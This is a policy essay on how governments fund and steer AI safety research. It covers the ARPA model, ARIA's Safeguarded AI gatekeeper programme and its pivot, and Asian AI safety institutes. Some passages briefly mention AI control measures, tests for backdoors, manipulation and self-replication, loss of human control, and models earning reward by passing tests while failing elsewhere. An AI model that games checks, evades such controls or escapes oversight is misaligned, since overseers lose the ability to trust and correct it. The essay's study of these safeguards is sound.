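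Baig and colleagues' experiment suggests an objection to this argument. If safety researchers agree about proposals little more often than chance, the government's experts may be no better at choosing proposals than anyone else's experts. But experts also notice when a finished project does not support its conclusions, and they know what access to ask a company for.

They are also available when something urgent happens. Officials needed Irving's advice on the Seoul commitments within days of his arrival, and the institute published its results on Mythos in less than a week. A ministry that had to advertise a contract, compare bids and check for conflicts of interest would have been too late in both cases. An intermediary could be on call under an existing contract, but it would still need security clearance, knowledge of government and the trust of ministers. An intermediary with all of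 these would closely resemble an institute.

A state therefore seems to need some experts of its own, though probably far fewer than the number of researchers it pays. If one person can follow ten projects closely, six could supervise the Alignment Project's first 60. Such a small group is vulnerable because losing three people would halve it. The institute could reduce the risk by making sure at least two people know each project well, and by asking those who leave to stay on as advisers, as Irving has done.

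## The power to change course: programme managers and the ARPA model

Experts inside a government can often tell when a project is no longer worth doing, but this helps only if someone has the power to stop it. Most public grants run for several years on a plan that the researchers wrote before they started. In AI, such a plan can go out of date before the first results arrive.

METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimated in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If officials take six months to choose a team for a two-year project, the project ends 30 months after they wrote the call for proposals. At that rate, the length would double a little over four times, so the systems available at the end could do tasks about 20 times as long as those available when the officials chose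 the problem.

Fast progress in AI can spoil a safety project. A team may spend two years explaining a model that nobody uses by the time the work is finished, or general-purpose models may gain the ability the team was trying to build. Suppose a team needs 18 months to train a model that writes mathematical proofs about software. If general-purpose models would have taken five years to reach the same standard, the public gains three and a half years. Even if the team does everything it promised, that gain shrinks to two months when general-purpose models get there in 20 months.

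DARPA plans to revise AI Forge's list of problems every six months, which helps it change the direction of future grants. To change current grants, a funder needs more authority over the research.

### How the ARPA model works

The US government founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), now DARPA, in 1958. Other agencies have since copied its way of funding research, in which temporary programme managers choose, steer and stop projects themselves. It usually works like this:

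1. The agency hires a scientist or engineer as a programme manager for three to five years.
2. The manager writes a thesis explaining what the programme should make possible, why it might work now and why nobody else is doing it. DARPA's managers answer questions that George Heilmeier, its director in the 1970s, drew up. One asks what midterm and final "exams" will show whether the work is succeeding.
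3. Once the agency's leaders approve the thesis, the manager invites proposals, takes advice from reviewers and decides which to fund, often backing rival methods.
4. Each contract sets milestones. The manager talks to the teams regularly and can change their milestones or move money between them.
5. The manager stops projects that miss their milestones or no longer matter, and leaves when the term ends.

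Stopping projects early lets an agency try more ideas. Suppose each project costs £1 million in its first year and another £2 million to finish. An agency with £30 million can fund ten projects if it finishes them all. If it stops half its projects after the first year, the average cost falls to £2 million and it can fund 15. This helps only if the agency can use the first-year milestone to tell a bad project from a slow one.

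In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) consider flexible administration and the authority of programme directors the key elements of the ARPA model. They recommend the model for research with a practical mission, on a technology early in its "S-curve", in a field where the existing system of innovation works badly. An S-curve plots a technology's performance against the effort put into it. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the technology approaches its limits.

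Parts of AI safety fit these conditions well. Methods for proving that an AI system will behave safely are immature, and companies have little reason to pay for them. The model fits less well where the goal is vague, because a manager who can't tell whether a project is succeeding has no good basis for stopping it.

The best evidence comes from ARPA-E, the US energy department's version, which made its first grants in 2009. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, who also worked on *Funding Breakthrough Research*, studied its internal records. They found that programme directors often passed over proposals with better scores and tended to favour those on which reviewers disagreed. This discretion could be useful in AI safety, where experts disagree so much about proposals that a panel's average score may mean very little.

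In a 2020 article in *Nature Energy*, Goldstein and three colleagues compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with rejected applicants and with other clean-energy start-ups. The funded firms patented more than the other groups. They did better commercially than the rejected applicants, but no better than other clean-energy start-ups. A 2017 review by the US National Academies found that about a quarter of ARPA-E's project teams had attracted further funding, though it was too early to expect any of them to have transformed the energy system.

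These results are encouraging, but 25 firms is a small sample, and ARPA-E may have picked firms that would have patented more anyway. The comparison also can't separate the benefit of steering projects from the benefit of choosing good ones.

### Strategic Computing

DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, its answer to Japan's Fifth Generation project, is a harder case for the ARPA model. DARPA published the plan in 1983 and expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years. It wanted a vehicle that could drive itself across country for the Army, an automated assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. All three depended on separate research into vision, speech, parallel computers and expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. The plan set dates by which each technology should be good enough to use in these systems.

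In *Strategic Computing* (2002), the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman describe how the programme failed to integrate its parts. The vehicle needed better computer vision than researchers could provide on schedule. In its first public demonstration, in 1985, it drove about a kilometre along an empty road near Denver at less than walking pace. It became faster, but shadows could still disrupt its vision. Preparing for each demonstration also left its builders less time to work on the underlying problems.

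The people in charge also changed. Robert Kahn, who had done much of the planning, left in 1985. Jacob Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office in 1987. He thought expert systems were mostly clever programming, and he cut AI research sharply. DARPA ended the vehicle project soon afterwards and put more emphasis on parallel computers. By the early 1990s, what remained had become part of a wider government programme in high-performance computing.

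Schwartz was right that expert systems had serious limits, and his cuts stopped DARPA from spending more on a timetable it could not meet. But some of the work on driving was more promising than it looked. Researchers the programme had funded at Carnegie Mellon University continued to develop their own vehicles. In 1995 one of their cars steered itself for about 98% of a journey from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while a person worked the accelerator and brakes.

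A manager who has the power to stop research can stop good research by mistake. A new manager can also end a programme simply because they disagree with the last one, so a cancellation is weak evidence that the original idea was bad.

### ARIA's plan for guaranteed safety

ARIA copied much of DARPA's model, including the temporary managers, whom it calls programme directors. It launched Safeguarded AI in April 2024 with a budget of £59 million, according to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024). The director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had spent years working out how mathematics could make AI reliable.

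Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, argued that testing could never give enough assurance about a powerful system. If a system passes 3,000 random tests, a statistician can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 attempts, but only in situations like the ones in the tests. Dalrymple wanted guarantees that covered every situation allowed by a mathematical model of the system's surroundings. In simplified form, one such guarantee is:

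*P(the AI system harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) ≤ ε*

Here ε is a level of risk that the people affected have agreed to accept, perhaps one in a million per year.

A "gatekeeper" would enforce the limit. For an electricity grid, engineers working with AI would first build a mathematical model and define what counts as harm. An AI system would then search for a proof that a proposed controller stays within the limit, and a much simpler program, which people could trust, would check the proof. If the check failed, a more cautious backup controller would take over. The weakest part of this scheme is the grid model, because a proof gives no protection against a danger the model leaves out. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of people to audit the models.

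The programme had three technical areas, each intended to answer a different objection. "Scaffolding" would build the language and tools for models and proofs, to answer people who thought nobody could define safety in the real world precisely enough. "Machine Learning" would train systems that met the definitions and still performed well, because many people expected provably safe AI to be uncompetitive. "Applications" would put a system into real use to show that organisations would adopt it.

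Dalrymple also hoped to change how countries and companies thought about the race to build advanced AI. In his simplified game-theory model, people believed a safe route would take 30 years of research and earn only 3% of the profit of unconstrained AI, so nobody had a reason to wait for it. He thought a successful programme might change these beliefs to 13 years and 6%. Each player would then be willing to take the safe route if it expected the others to do the same. These numbers were all assumptions. The first aim was still ambitious, because he wanted a demonstration in something like grid management to help persuade the world to use superhuman AI only under mathematical guarantees.

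### The £18 million grant

ARIA planned to give the whole machine-learning area to one organisation. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), its call for proposals published that June, offered a single grant of £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, for work in 2026 and 2027. The winner had to be a British non-profit with excellent security and a board devoted to the public interest, and had to raise at least £3.6 million from other funders. Applicants could write up to 10 pages about their research and 40 about their organisation.

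Applications closed on October 1, 2025. ARIA announced on November 28 that it had dropped the grant, but it seems to have decided around the deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls telling two colleagues just before the deadline that he would probably choose none of the bids. The last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that ordinary models would soon have many of the abilities he had wanted to pay a special team to develop. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

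Few public funders could cancel nearly a third of a programme so quickly. It helps that ARIA does not try to spend its whole budget. In 2025–26 it spent £152 million of the £184 million Parliament had authorised, according to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). A funder that looks bad when it underspends has a reason to fund the best available bid, even if no bid is worth the money.

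The speed was less welcome to applicants, who had been preparing long proposals and looking for other funders. ARIA had reduced this burden by paying up to five teams to develop their bids for three and a half months, but other teams could apply at their own expense. If researchers come to expect sudden cancellations, the best of them may stop applying. Paying every shortlisted team for its time would be a cheap way to avoid this.

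### A new director and a new thesis

In the applications area, ARIA next cancelled the planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids, but let the existing projects finish. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him as director. The programme's new thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, came out in May 2026.

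| | 2024 plan | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Show that powerful AI can work behind a gatekeeper, and build agreement to deploy it only in this way | Let AI agents produce software and models that come with proofs, and so make society more resilient |
| The £18 million | A new or affiliated non-profit to do the machine learning | More and broader verification tools |
| First applications | Physical systems, such as electricity grids and supply chains | Cybersecurity |
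| Planned end | End of 2027 | End of 2027 |

Ammann gives two reasons for the change. AI had progressed faster than ARIA expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

The programme's tools are meant for large numbers of AI agents working at once. One planned tool is a database that can reject a change unless it comes with a valid proof. The agents would find the proofs. Because a flawless proof of the wrong property is useless, people would concentrate on whether the specifications describe the right properties.

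Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because verified software has already done well there. In DARPA's HACMS programme, a verified operating-system core and other components resisted repeated attacks by professional testers on real machines, including a helicopter that could carry a crew. Writing correctness proofs by hand becomes very expensive as software grows, and Ammann hopes AI can reduce the cost. ARIA now accepts applications year-round from teams that want to build verified security software. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the teams will work in eight-week sprints, and a separate group will attack what they build.

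### Good steering or a lost mission

The argument that the programme changed course wisely is strongest for the £18 million grant. Ammann points to an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program for analysing biological data, a job that would have taken human engineers between two and 17 weeks. The result supports Dalrymple's view that general-purpose models were improving quickly, although rebuilding a program is different from proving it correct. The grant was also small by the standards of AI companies. If a senior researcher costs $2 million a year, £18 million would pay for about six researchers for two years, with nothing left for computers. A team of that size would have struggled to stay ahead of those companies.

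The new work is also easier to judge. Professional attackers either break into a verified component or fail to, and they can try again every eight weeks. It would have been harder to tell whether the original programme had changed the world's beliefs about AI.

But the programme has moved a long way from its first aim. A verified firewall can keep out an attacker who uses AI, but it doesn't control what a powerful AI system does once a company has deployed it. Faster progress by commercial developers also can't replace everything the £18 million would have bought, because ARIA wanted to create an institution that would do advanced AI research under strict public-interest rules.

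ARIA has an answer to part of this. *Safeguarded AI*, an earlier version of the programme's page, says AI progress has disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make dangerous dual-use AI openly available. If anyone can use a powerful model without a gatekeeper, a gatekeeper protects only the people who choose to have one, so it makes more sense to strengthen everybody's defences. However, this hypothesis was not one of the three that the technical areas set out to test, so an outsider would have found it hard to predict that its failure would redirect the programme.

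Another difficulty is that AI companies could benefit from ARIA's tools without adopting any guarantees. ARIA will give the tools away and hopes companies will use them to train models in formal reasoning. Proofs are good training material because a model can't earn a reward by passing a few tests while failing elsewhere. Better reasoning might make future systems easier to verify, but it would also make them more capable.

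Cancelling the grant looks like a good course correction, but ARIA has largely abandoned the programme's original aim. That may still have been right. Part of the old plan survives, since Ammann's thesis lists controllers with monitors and certified backups among its possible later applications. But the programme has only until the end of 2027 to reach them, and ARIA changed direction before anyone knew whether a gatekeeper could work in a real power grid.

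### Who should judge a change of course

Dalrymple and Ammann know the programme better than anyone, but they can hardly be neutral about their own decisions. ARIA's board is supposed to question how the agency spends its money while protecting its appetite for risk. ARIA also introduced yearly evaluations of its programmes in 2025–26. Its chair, Matt Clifford, is generous to Safeguarded AI when he writes in the annual report that ARIA's AI programmes have made bold revisions while staying true to their original intent.

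Kathleen Fisher, who became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, created HACMS at DARPA. She is unusually well qualified to assess verified software, but she also has good reason to like a programme that builds on her own success. Dalrymple suggested the verified firewall before she arrived, though he already knew she was coming.

Parliament can be more independent. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee first questioned ARIA's leaders on September 3, 2025 (*Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, 2025). That was about a month before the deadline for the £18 million grant, so a later hearing would have to examine the cancellation. Members of Parliament can ask whether the new aim still deserves £59 million, but most of them cannot tell whether a proof system is any good. If ministers or Parliament had to approve each change in advance, ARIA would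 lose the flexibility that justifies the model.

Outsiders also have limited information, because the law that created ARIA left it outside Britain's Freedom of Information Act. Journalists can still find out a good deal about where the money goes. Amin and Wichers, in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, criticised ARIA for supporting American companies and venture capital projects. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to teams in Britain. Such an investigation can expose doubtful spending but is less useful for judging whether ARIA was right to stop a line of research.

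It would be better to let directors change course quickly and have independent experts review the decision later. ARIA's cancelled call contains the basis for a good test. In it, ARIA asked applicants to propose measures of success, test off-the-shelf tools on them, and forecast how the scores would change over two years, taking general AI progress into account. At the end of 2027, reviewers could apply similar measures to ordinary models. If the models do as well as ARIA hoped the special team would, Dalrymple's forecast was correct; otherwise, the field lost two years of work because of the cancellation. UK AISI has the expertise to run this test, but it signed a collaboration agreement with ARIA in July 2025, so some reviewers should come from elsewhere.

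### X-Labs

The US National Science Foundation is trying a different kind of flexibility with X-Labs, independent research teams that receive money as they reach milestones. In May 2026 it announced $1.5 billion for them over ten years. The Institute for Progress' *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* argues for such teams partly on the grounds that DARPA's project grants do not give an institution the long-term support it needs for exploratory work.

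According to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*, each team first gets up to $1.5 million for nine months of planning, starting in December 2026. NSF will then choose which teams receive $10–50 million a year for two to three years, and later which of those continue for a similar period. A team that completes every phase could cost about $40 million to $300 million, so the $1.5 billion budget would pay for between five and 36 such teams.

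This gives researchers more freedom than the ARPA model and officials less, because NSF makes its main decisions only every two or three years. That suits a team building a new scientific instrument, but an AI safety team could spend most of a phase on a problem that general-purpose models had already solved, unless it chose to change direction itself. AI safety is not among the topics NSF had announced for 2026, although AI for physical systems is.

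NSF also left many terms open so it could negotiate them with each team. By its June 30 webinar for applicants, less than four weeks before the first proposals on quantum systems were due, it had not yet written the criteria for choosing which teams would go beyond the planning phase. It promised to give teams the criteria later but did not say when.

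## State-led AI safety research in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Almost all the programmes described so far are British or American. The theory of the developmental state comes from East Asia, where China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore now each have a body that they present as an AI safety institute. The theory suggests three questions about each country:

1. Is there a lead agency with authority?
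2. Does it have independent technical judgement?
3. Does support for researchers depend on results?

Official announcements only partly answer these questions. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of national AI policies, Tran (2026) points out that an announcement establishes an institution's mandate, but evidence that the institution works has to come from what it has done. English-language evidence on how China funds and carries out its policies is also patchy. Tran treats such gaps as open questions, not as proof that a country lacks some ability.

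### Who sets China's priorities

China has no single agency that chooses which AI safety problems to research. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, has a great deal of power over companies. Since August 2023, providers of AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Providers must show, among other things, that their models are reliable, avoid discrimination and uphold "core socialist values".

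A standards committee, TC260, works out the technical details. Its April 2025 standard for generative AI covers 31 categories of risk. Zhang and colleagues find that China's rules deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security rather than catastrophes, although TC260's non-binding safety framework also mentions weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control.

The AI safety working group of TC260, a standards committee, may be China's closest equivalent to a lead agency. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*, an October 2026 essay, calls the group arguably the country's most consequential AI safety body. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, who runs the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. The vice-chairs come from the national computer emergency team, a security testing centre, a police research institute and CAICT, the industry ministry's main think tank on AI, according to the newsletter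 *AI Safety in China #26*. TC260's priorities for 2026 include standards for AI agents, safety guardrails and chatbots that imitate people, but it does not award research grants.

The group has plenty of expertise but is not very independent. Zhou, who is in charge of writing safety standards, also runs the laboratory that develops the InternLM models. The group has the close ties to industry that Peter Evans described, but it is harder to find the protection he thought officials needed to set their own goals.

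Other parts of the government are also involved. On June 29, 2026, a meeting chaired by Premier Li Qiang called for better rules on AI testing and certification. In *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026), Trivium China interprets this as preparation for controlling model releases. Two weeks later, the authorities had begun building a safety benchmark that covers problems such as data leaks and false answers, Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

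### An institute without its own staff

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, but its role seems narrower than that of a lead agency. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and does not seem designed to test models.

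*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a follow-up article by the same three researchers in AI Frontiers, reported that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget. An official from China's powerful planning commission had publicly confirmed that the government backed CnAISDA, but the exact relationship between the two was unclear.

Singer and colleagues think a network suited the government because it let the government avoid picking a winner among rival institutions. By contrast, MITI, which Chalmers Johnson called a pilot agency, drew its authority from being in charge. A network sustains several groups, but no one in it is responsible for identifying research that all of them have neglected and funding it.

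Some of CnAISDA's members do test models. CAICT, for instance, examined 15 Chinese code-writing models in 2025 and rated two high-risk. Shanghai AI Lab has tested Chinese and foreign models for frontier risks, using UK AISI's Inspect software. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of the members' evaluations is sometimes unclear.

### What China funds, and what is known about it

China's national science foundation funds some research of the kind that AI safety researchers do. Its call for proposals on explainable and general AI methods, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南* (2026), treats poor robustness and poor explainability as basic scientific problems in deep learning. Applicants can study why deep learning works, or look for methods that combine learning with explicit rules. One stated purpose is to support China's leading position in international scientific competition.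 An interpretability researcher might well win a grant, but the foundation would be funding the work to make AI better as much as to make it safer.

The government's largest ambitions for AI research appear in a separate national programme on "next-generation" AI. *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (2026), the year's first call from the Office of the National Science and Technology Major Program on Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence, lists six two-year tasks. The first is to build AI agents that can form scientific hypotheses and design experiments. The programme's overall goal is world leadership in AI theory, technology and applications. It includes better laws and ethical standards, but most of it concerns technology and industry.

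Nobody outside the government seems to know how much of this money reaches safety research. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) notes that Chinese donors gave 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023, but the figures do not separate out AI safety. According to an older Sixth Tone article, Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, believed that China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research. A grant programme on generative AI safety had just begun. Without a total, one can't say whether China spends more or less than Britain on safety research.

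Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up 58% from around 36 in June 2025. This comparison covers only two months and does not measure quality. Of the 28 main research groups, 20 were at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab helped write about one paper in ten. The growth is evidence of activity, but it doesn't show that the state caused it, since university researchers may have chosen the subject themselves.

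ChinaTalk makes a good case that the state matters more in China because researchers have few alternatives. Independent safety groups have almost no money. Chinese charities operate under party leadership, and foreign non-profits must register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner. The remaining institutions are large and state-backed, and all have broader missions, so safety competes with their other work. In the United States, a young researcher can join a small non-profit and spend years on an idea that neither the government nor a frontier developer considers important. A researcher in China would probably have to persuade an established institution first. If officials there overlook a problem, fewer people can correct them.

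### Cities and companies

Local governments also influence AI research in China. Beijing and Shanghai, which both rank as provinces, have backed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Lab. Beijing also has its own safety institute. The organisers of the next-generation AI programme encourage local governments and companies to contribute resources to its research. This brings in more money but gives contributors some influence, and local governments usually want growth. Early policies on large models in China's three biggest AI centres were mainly meant to speed up development, though they included provisions on ethics and testing.

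Companies decide much of what happens in practice. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterwards. But AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed similar international commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication, but it did not publish the results.

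Chinese regulators can keep a product off the market if it fails its assessment, which gives companies a strong reason to pass. It is unclear whether a research group ever loses funding because of disappointing safety work.

### Japan's institute and the Cabinet Office's verdict

Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened in February 2024 as part of the IPA, a public information-technology agency. The IPA answers to the Digital Agency and to the economy ministry, METI, the successor to MITI. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) describes itself as a body in which 12 ministries and agencies and five research organisations take part, which differs from the powerful lead agency that a reader of Johnson might expect. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy on AI safety, and the institute's director chairs a committee that oversees projects.

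The best evidence on how state direction works in Japan is *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (April 2026), an unusually frank Cabinet Office plan for strengthening the country's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI). J-AISI had 31 staff, some of them shared with other organisations, and had received ¥380 million (about $2.4 million) in a supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. The Cabinet Office concluded that the institute could not build its own testing tools or carry out its own evaluations. J-AISI also did not direct the national research institutes, which had the expertise it lacked.

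J-AISI gave other countries, under its own name, a dataset that the National Institute of Informatics had created for making Japanese language models safer. It also released as its own an automatic test for harmful answers that contractors including the electronics company NEC had built. Otherwise it mostly wrote guides for companies. It did not check models for backdoors or for attempts to manipulate people.

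The Cabinet Office had a reason to be critical, because a ruling-party panel had proposed giving it joint responsibility for the institute. But its examples are specific, and the other ministries involved could easily have disputed them.

### Japan's plan to catch up

In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 staff at Japan's AI safety institute, which would match Britain's. The Cabinet Office plans to grow more slowly, to 60 in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. In July 2026 the cabinet approved a new version of its AI plan that again called for a much stronger institute, partly because of the danger of AI cyberattacks, according to Jiji Press's *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*.

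A supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 has already given J-AISI ¥8.8 billion (about $55 million), 23 times the earlier sum and roughly two-thirds of UK AISI's planned annual budget. Some of it will pay for research with a clear direction. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology will study the safety of robots that work alongside people, and J-AISI will develop tests for AI agents and for answers in Japanese.

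J-AISI's funding has grown far faster than its staff, so it will probably have to pass much of the money to contractors and the national institutes. It will then need staff who can judge the quality of their work. The government planned to lend it about 13 officials from other ministries for a year or two, mainly for administration, guidelines and security. They could help run the institute but can't replace researchers. The ruling-party panel recommended letting J-AISI pay more than normal civil service salaries, which would do more to improve its technical judgement.

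Its independence is also uncertain. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also a senior executive at the insurance group Sompo. An insurer has less to gain from a lenient test than an AI developer does, but she has two demanding jobs. The institute's proposed purpose could be a bigger problem. The Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to help make Japan the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI in. Good tests can help by giving customers confidence, but an institute with this aim might hesitate to publish a finding that slowed down a Japanese product.

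### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024, with plans for about 30 staff. The institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state laboratory under the science ministry. The AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, lets the science minister run a safety institute whose tasks include research on risks and evaluation methods. This is a firmer legal basis than the American centre has. But the same ministry promotes Korean AI and the laboratory develops it, so the institute has two reasons to be careful about criticising Korean AI.

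In May 2024 Singapore's government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. Two public bodies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the National Research Foundation, had started the centre in 2022 with S$50 million, only part of which was meant for AI safety. The rest was for privacy technology and other work. University researchers are used to publishing what they find, which should help their independence, but they have no authority over companies. IMDA has some, but it is responsible for developing the digital industry as well as regulating it.

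Japan's Cabinet Office classifies South Korea, Singapore and Canada as countries that rely on outside researchers and open-source software to produce practical guidance, in contrast to Britain and the United States, which have tried to build technical expertise inside government. The classification is only one line long, but it fits how Singapore has set research direction.

Singapore's main contribution has been bringing researchers together to agree on priorities. In May 2026 it hosted the meeting behind the Singapore Consensus, an international research agenda that researchers are not obliged to follow. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a steering committee of 14, including an IMDA official, two professors from Singapore's universities, Zhou Bowen and several others from Chinese institutions. A small country can't pay for research on every problem in the agenda,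 but it can bring American and Chinese experts together to discuss them.

### Strict with industry, less strict with safety

South Korea still makes state support for companies depend on their performance, as it did under Park Chung-hee. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to develop Korean AI models with public support, and planned to compare them every six months and drop the weakest. In January 2026 it eliminated two, including one led by Naver, the country's largest internet company.

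Japan's government will give a group led by SoftBank up to ¥1 trillion over five years to develop a Japanese model, with payments after the first year dependent on progress (Chen, 2026, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI leadership*). The first payment, ¥387.3 billion, is 44 times the supplementary budget of Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI). The Cabinet Office's plan for J-AISI sets out activities and staff numbers but does not tie funding to results.

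Officials can compare a new model with foreign ones, but progress in safety is harder to measure. The most urgent task of Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is quite easy to check, however. The Cabinet Office expects it to build test facilities and then assess dangers such as help with chemical and biological weapons. Officials could withhold part of a later budget until the institute had tested a leading model itself and published a summary.

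Japan's funding amounts suggest that safety comes second to growth there, and the aims of China's research programmes suggest the same about China. Singer and colleagues also reach this conclusion about China. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. His statement may encourage officials to fund more safety research, but it is not evidence that they have.

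State planning has also helped safety in some ways. Takaichi's instruction and the new budget gave J-AISI a chance to do its own testing within about two years of its opening. China may have a more lasting advantage, because its regulators, unlike UK AISI, can write a better safeguard into the requirements for releasing a product. Zhou Bowen's two jobs compromise his independence, but they also let him take a method from a laboratory to a national standard. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that a model should not cross, including for biological weapons and loss of control. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators make companies adopt policies of this kind. That would give Chinese developers a reason to use research on catastrophic risks that they can now ignore.

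## Research into checking that AI rules are kept

A rule requiring companies to use safety research achieves little if nobody can check whether they obey it. Research into how to check compliance seems to suit state direction better than alignment research does, partly because the government is the main user. Hardly anyone else would buy a device for checking a treaty, so companies have little reason to invent one. Officials can also state the goal in numbers, such as detecting 95% of forbidden training runs with no more than one false alarm a year.

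The other parties to a treaty must also trust the device. A detection rate researchers measured with cooperative volunteers may not hold against a country that wants to cheat, and governments may refuse to sign a treaty however good the detection is. The best evidence on these problems comes from Project Vela, an American programme that began in 1959 to detect nuclear tests.

### The panel behind Project Vela

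By the late 1950s radioactive fallout had alarmed the public, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were discussing a ban on nuclear tests. Scientists could easily detect explosions in the air or the ocean, but underground explosions were much harder to detect because they shake the ground in a similar way to earthquakes.

In 1958 experts from both sides met in Geneva and recommended a network of 160 to 170 stations on land. Its designer expected it to identify 90% of events as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, equal to 5,000 tons of TNT. But the experts had data from only one contained underground nuclear test, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) notes. When the United States carried out more tests that October, its scientists decided the network would be reliable only above about 20 kilotons.

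President Eisenhower's science adviser asked a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner how to improve detection. The panel reported in March 1959 and recommended, among other things, modern instruments for 100 to 200 of the world's existing earthquake stations. It suggested spending about $18 million a year on such improvements, roughly 25 times the $0.7 million or so that American seismology had been receiving. It also suggested spending $12 million a year for two years on test explosions. The government provided the money for seismology.

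The Defense Department started Vela that September and gave it to ARPA, now DARPA. According to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), the programme was meant to detect smaller explosions, distinguish them from earthquakes and develop methods for inspecting suspicious sites. By 1970 it had spent $202 million on seismology. The government needed the results because its policy was to sign a ban only with an effective control system, as *Vela Uniform, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions* explained at the time.

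### What Vela achieved

Before Vela, earthquake stations usually recorded on paper that few outsiders saw. Vela paid for a worldwide network of about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States, that all recorded in the same format. It also built groups of instruments in the United States to detect Soviet tests. The first, in Oklahoma, seemed able to pick up a one-kiloton explosion from more than 2,000 miles away. But at first scientists could not reliably tell explosions below about five kilotons from earthquakes.

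Some of Vela's most useful results concerned earthquakes. By 1962 researchers had found that the Soviet Union had about 170 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4, not 600 as they had thought. This meant far fewer false alarms, so American officials now expected only 10 to 15 larger events a year to remain unexplained. They reduced the number of inspections they wanted on Soviet territory from as many as 20 a year to between eight and ten. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept two or three.

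The number of inspections mattered because it affected the chance of catching a secret test. If a year had 12 unexplained earthquakes and one secret test, inspecting three of those events at random would find the test 23% of the time, and inspecting eight would find it 62% of the time. Seismologists could calculate these percentages but not decide which was high enough to justify signing a treaty.

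The two sides never agreed on a number. In 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, and left underground tests legal. The treaty did not mention verification, because each country relied on its own means of detection. The United States soon used Vela satellites to detect the light and electromagnetic signals of explosions, according to DARPA's *Vela*.

By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground nuclear tests to the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, had told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look the same as five-kiloton explosions, but the real number was approximately zero.

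### Military money and political arguments

Some object that military money distorted Vela's science. The Defense Department also planned to use some of Vela's nuclear explosions to study weapons effects. Seismologists came to depend on a funder whose interests changed. ARPA's budget for seismic research fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, before adjusting for inflation. As ARPA later concentrated on building data systems, universities did much less of the research. Congress set up a separate university programme in the 1990s, but its funding was so unstable that many leading seismologists stayed away.

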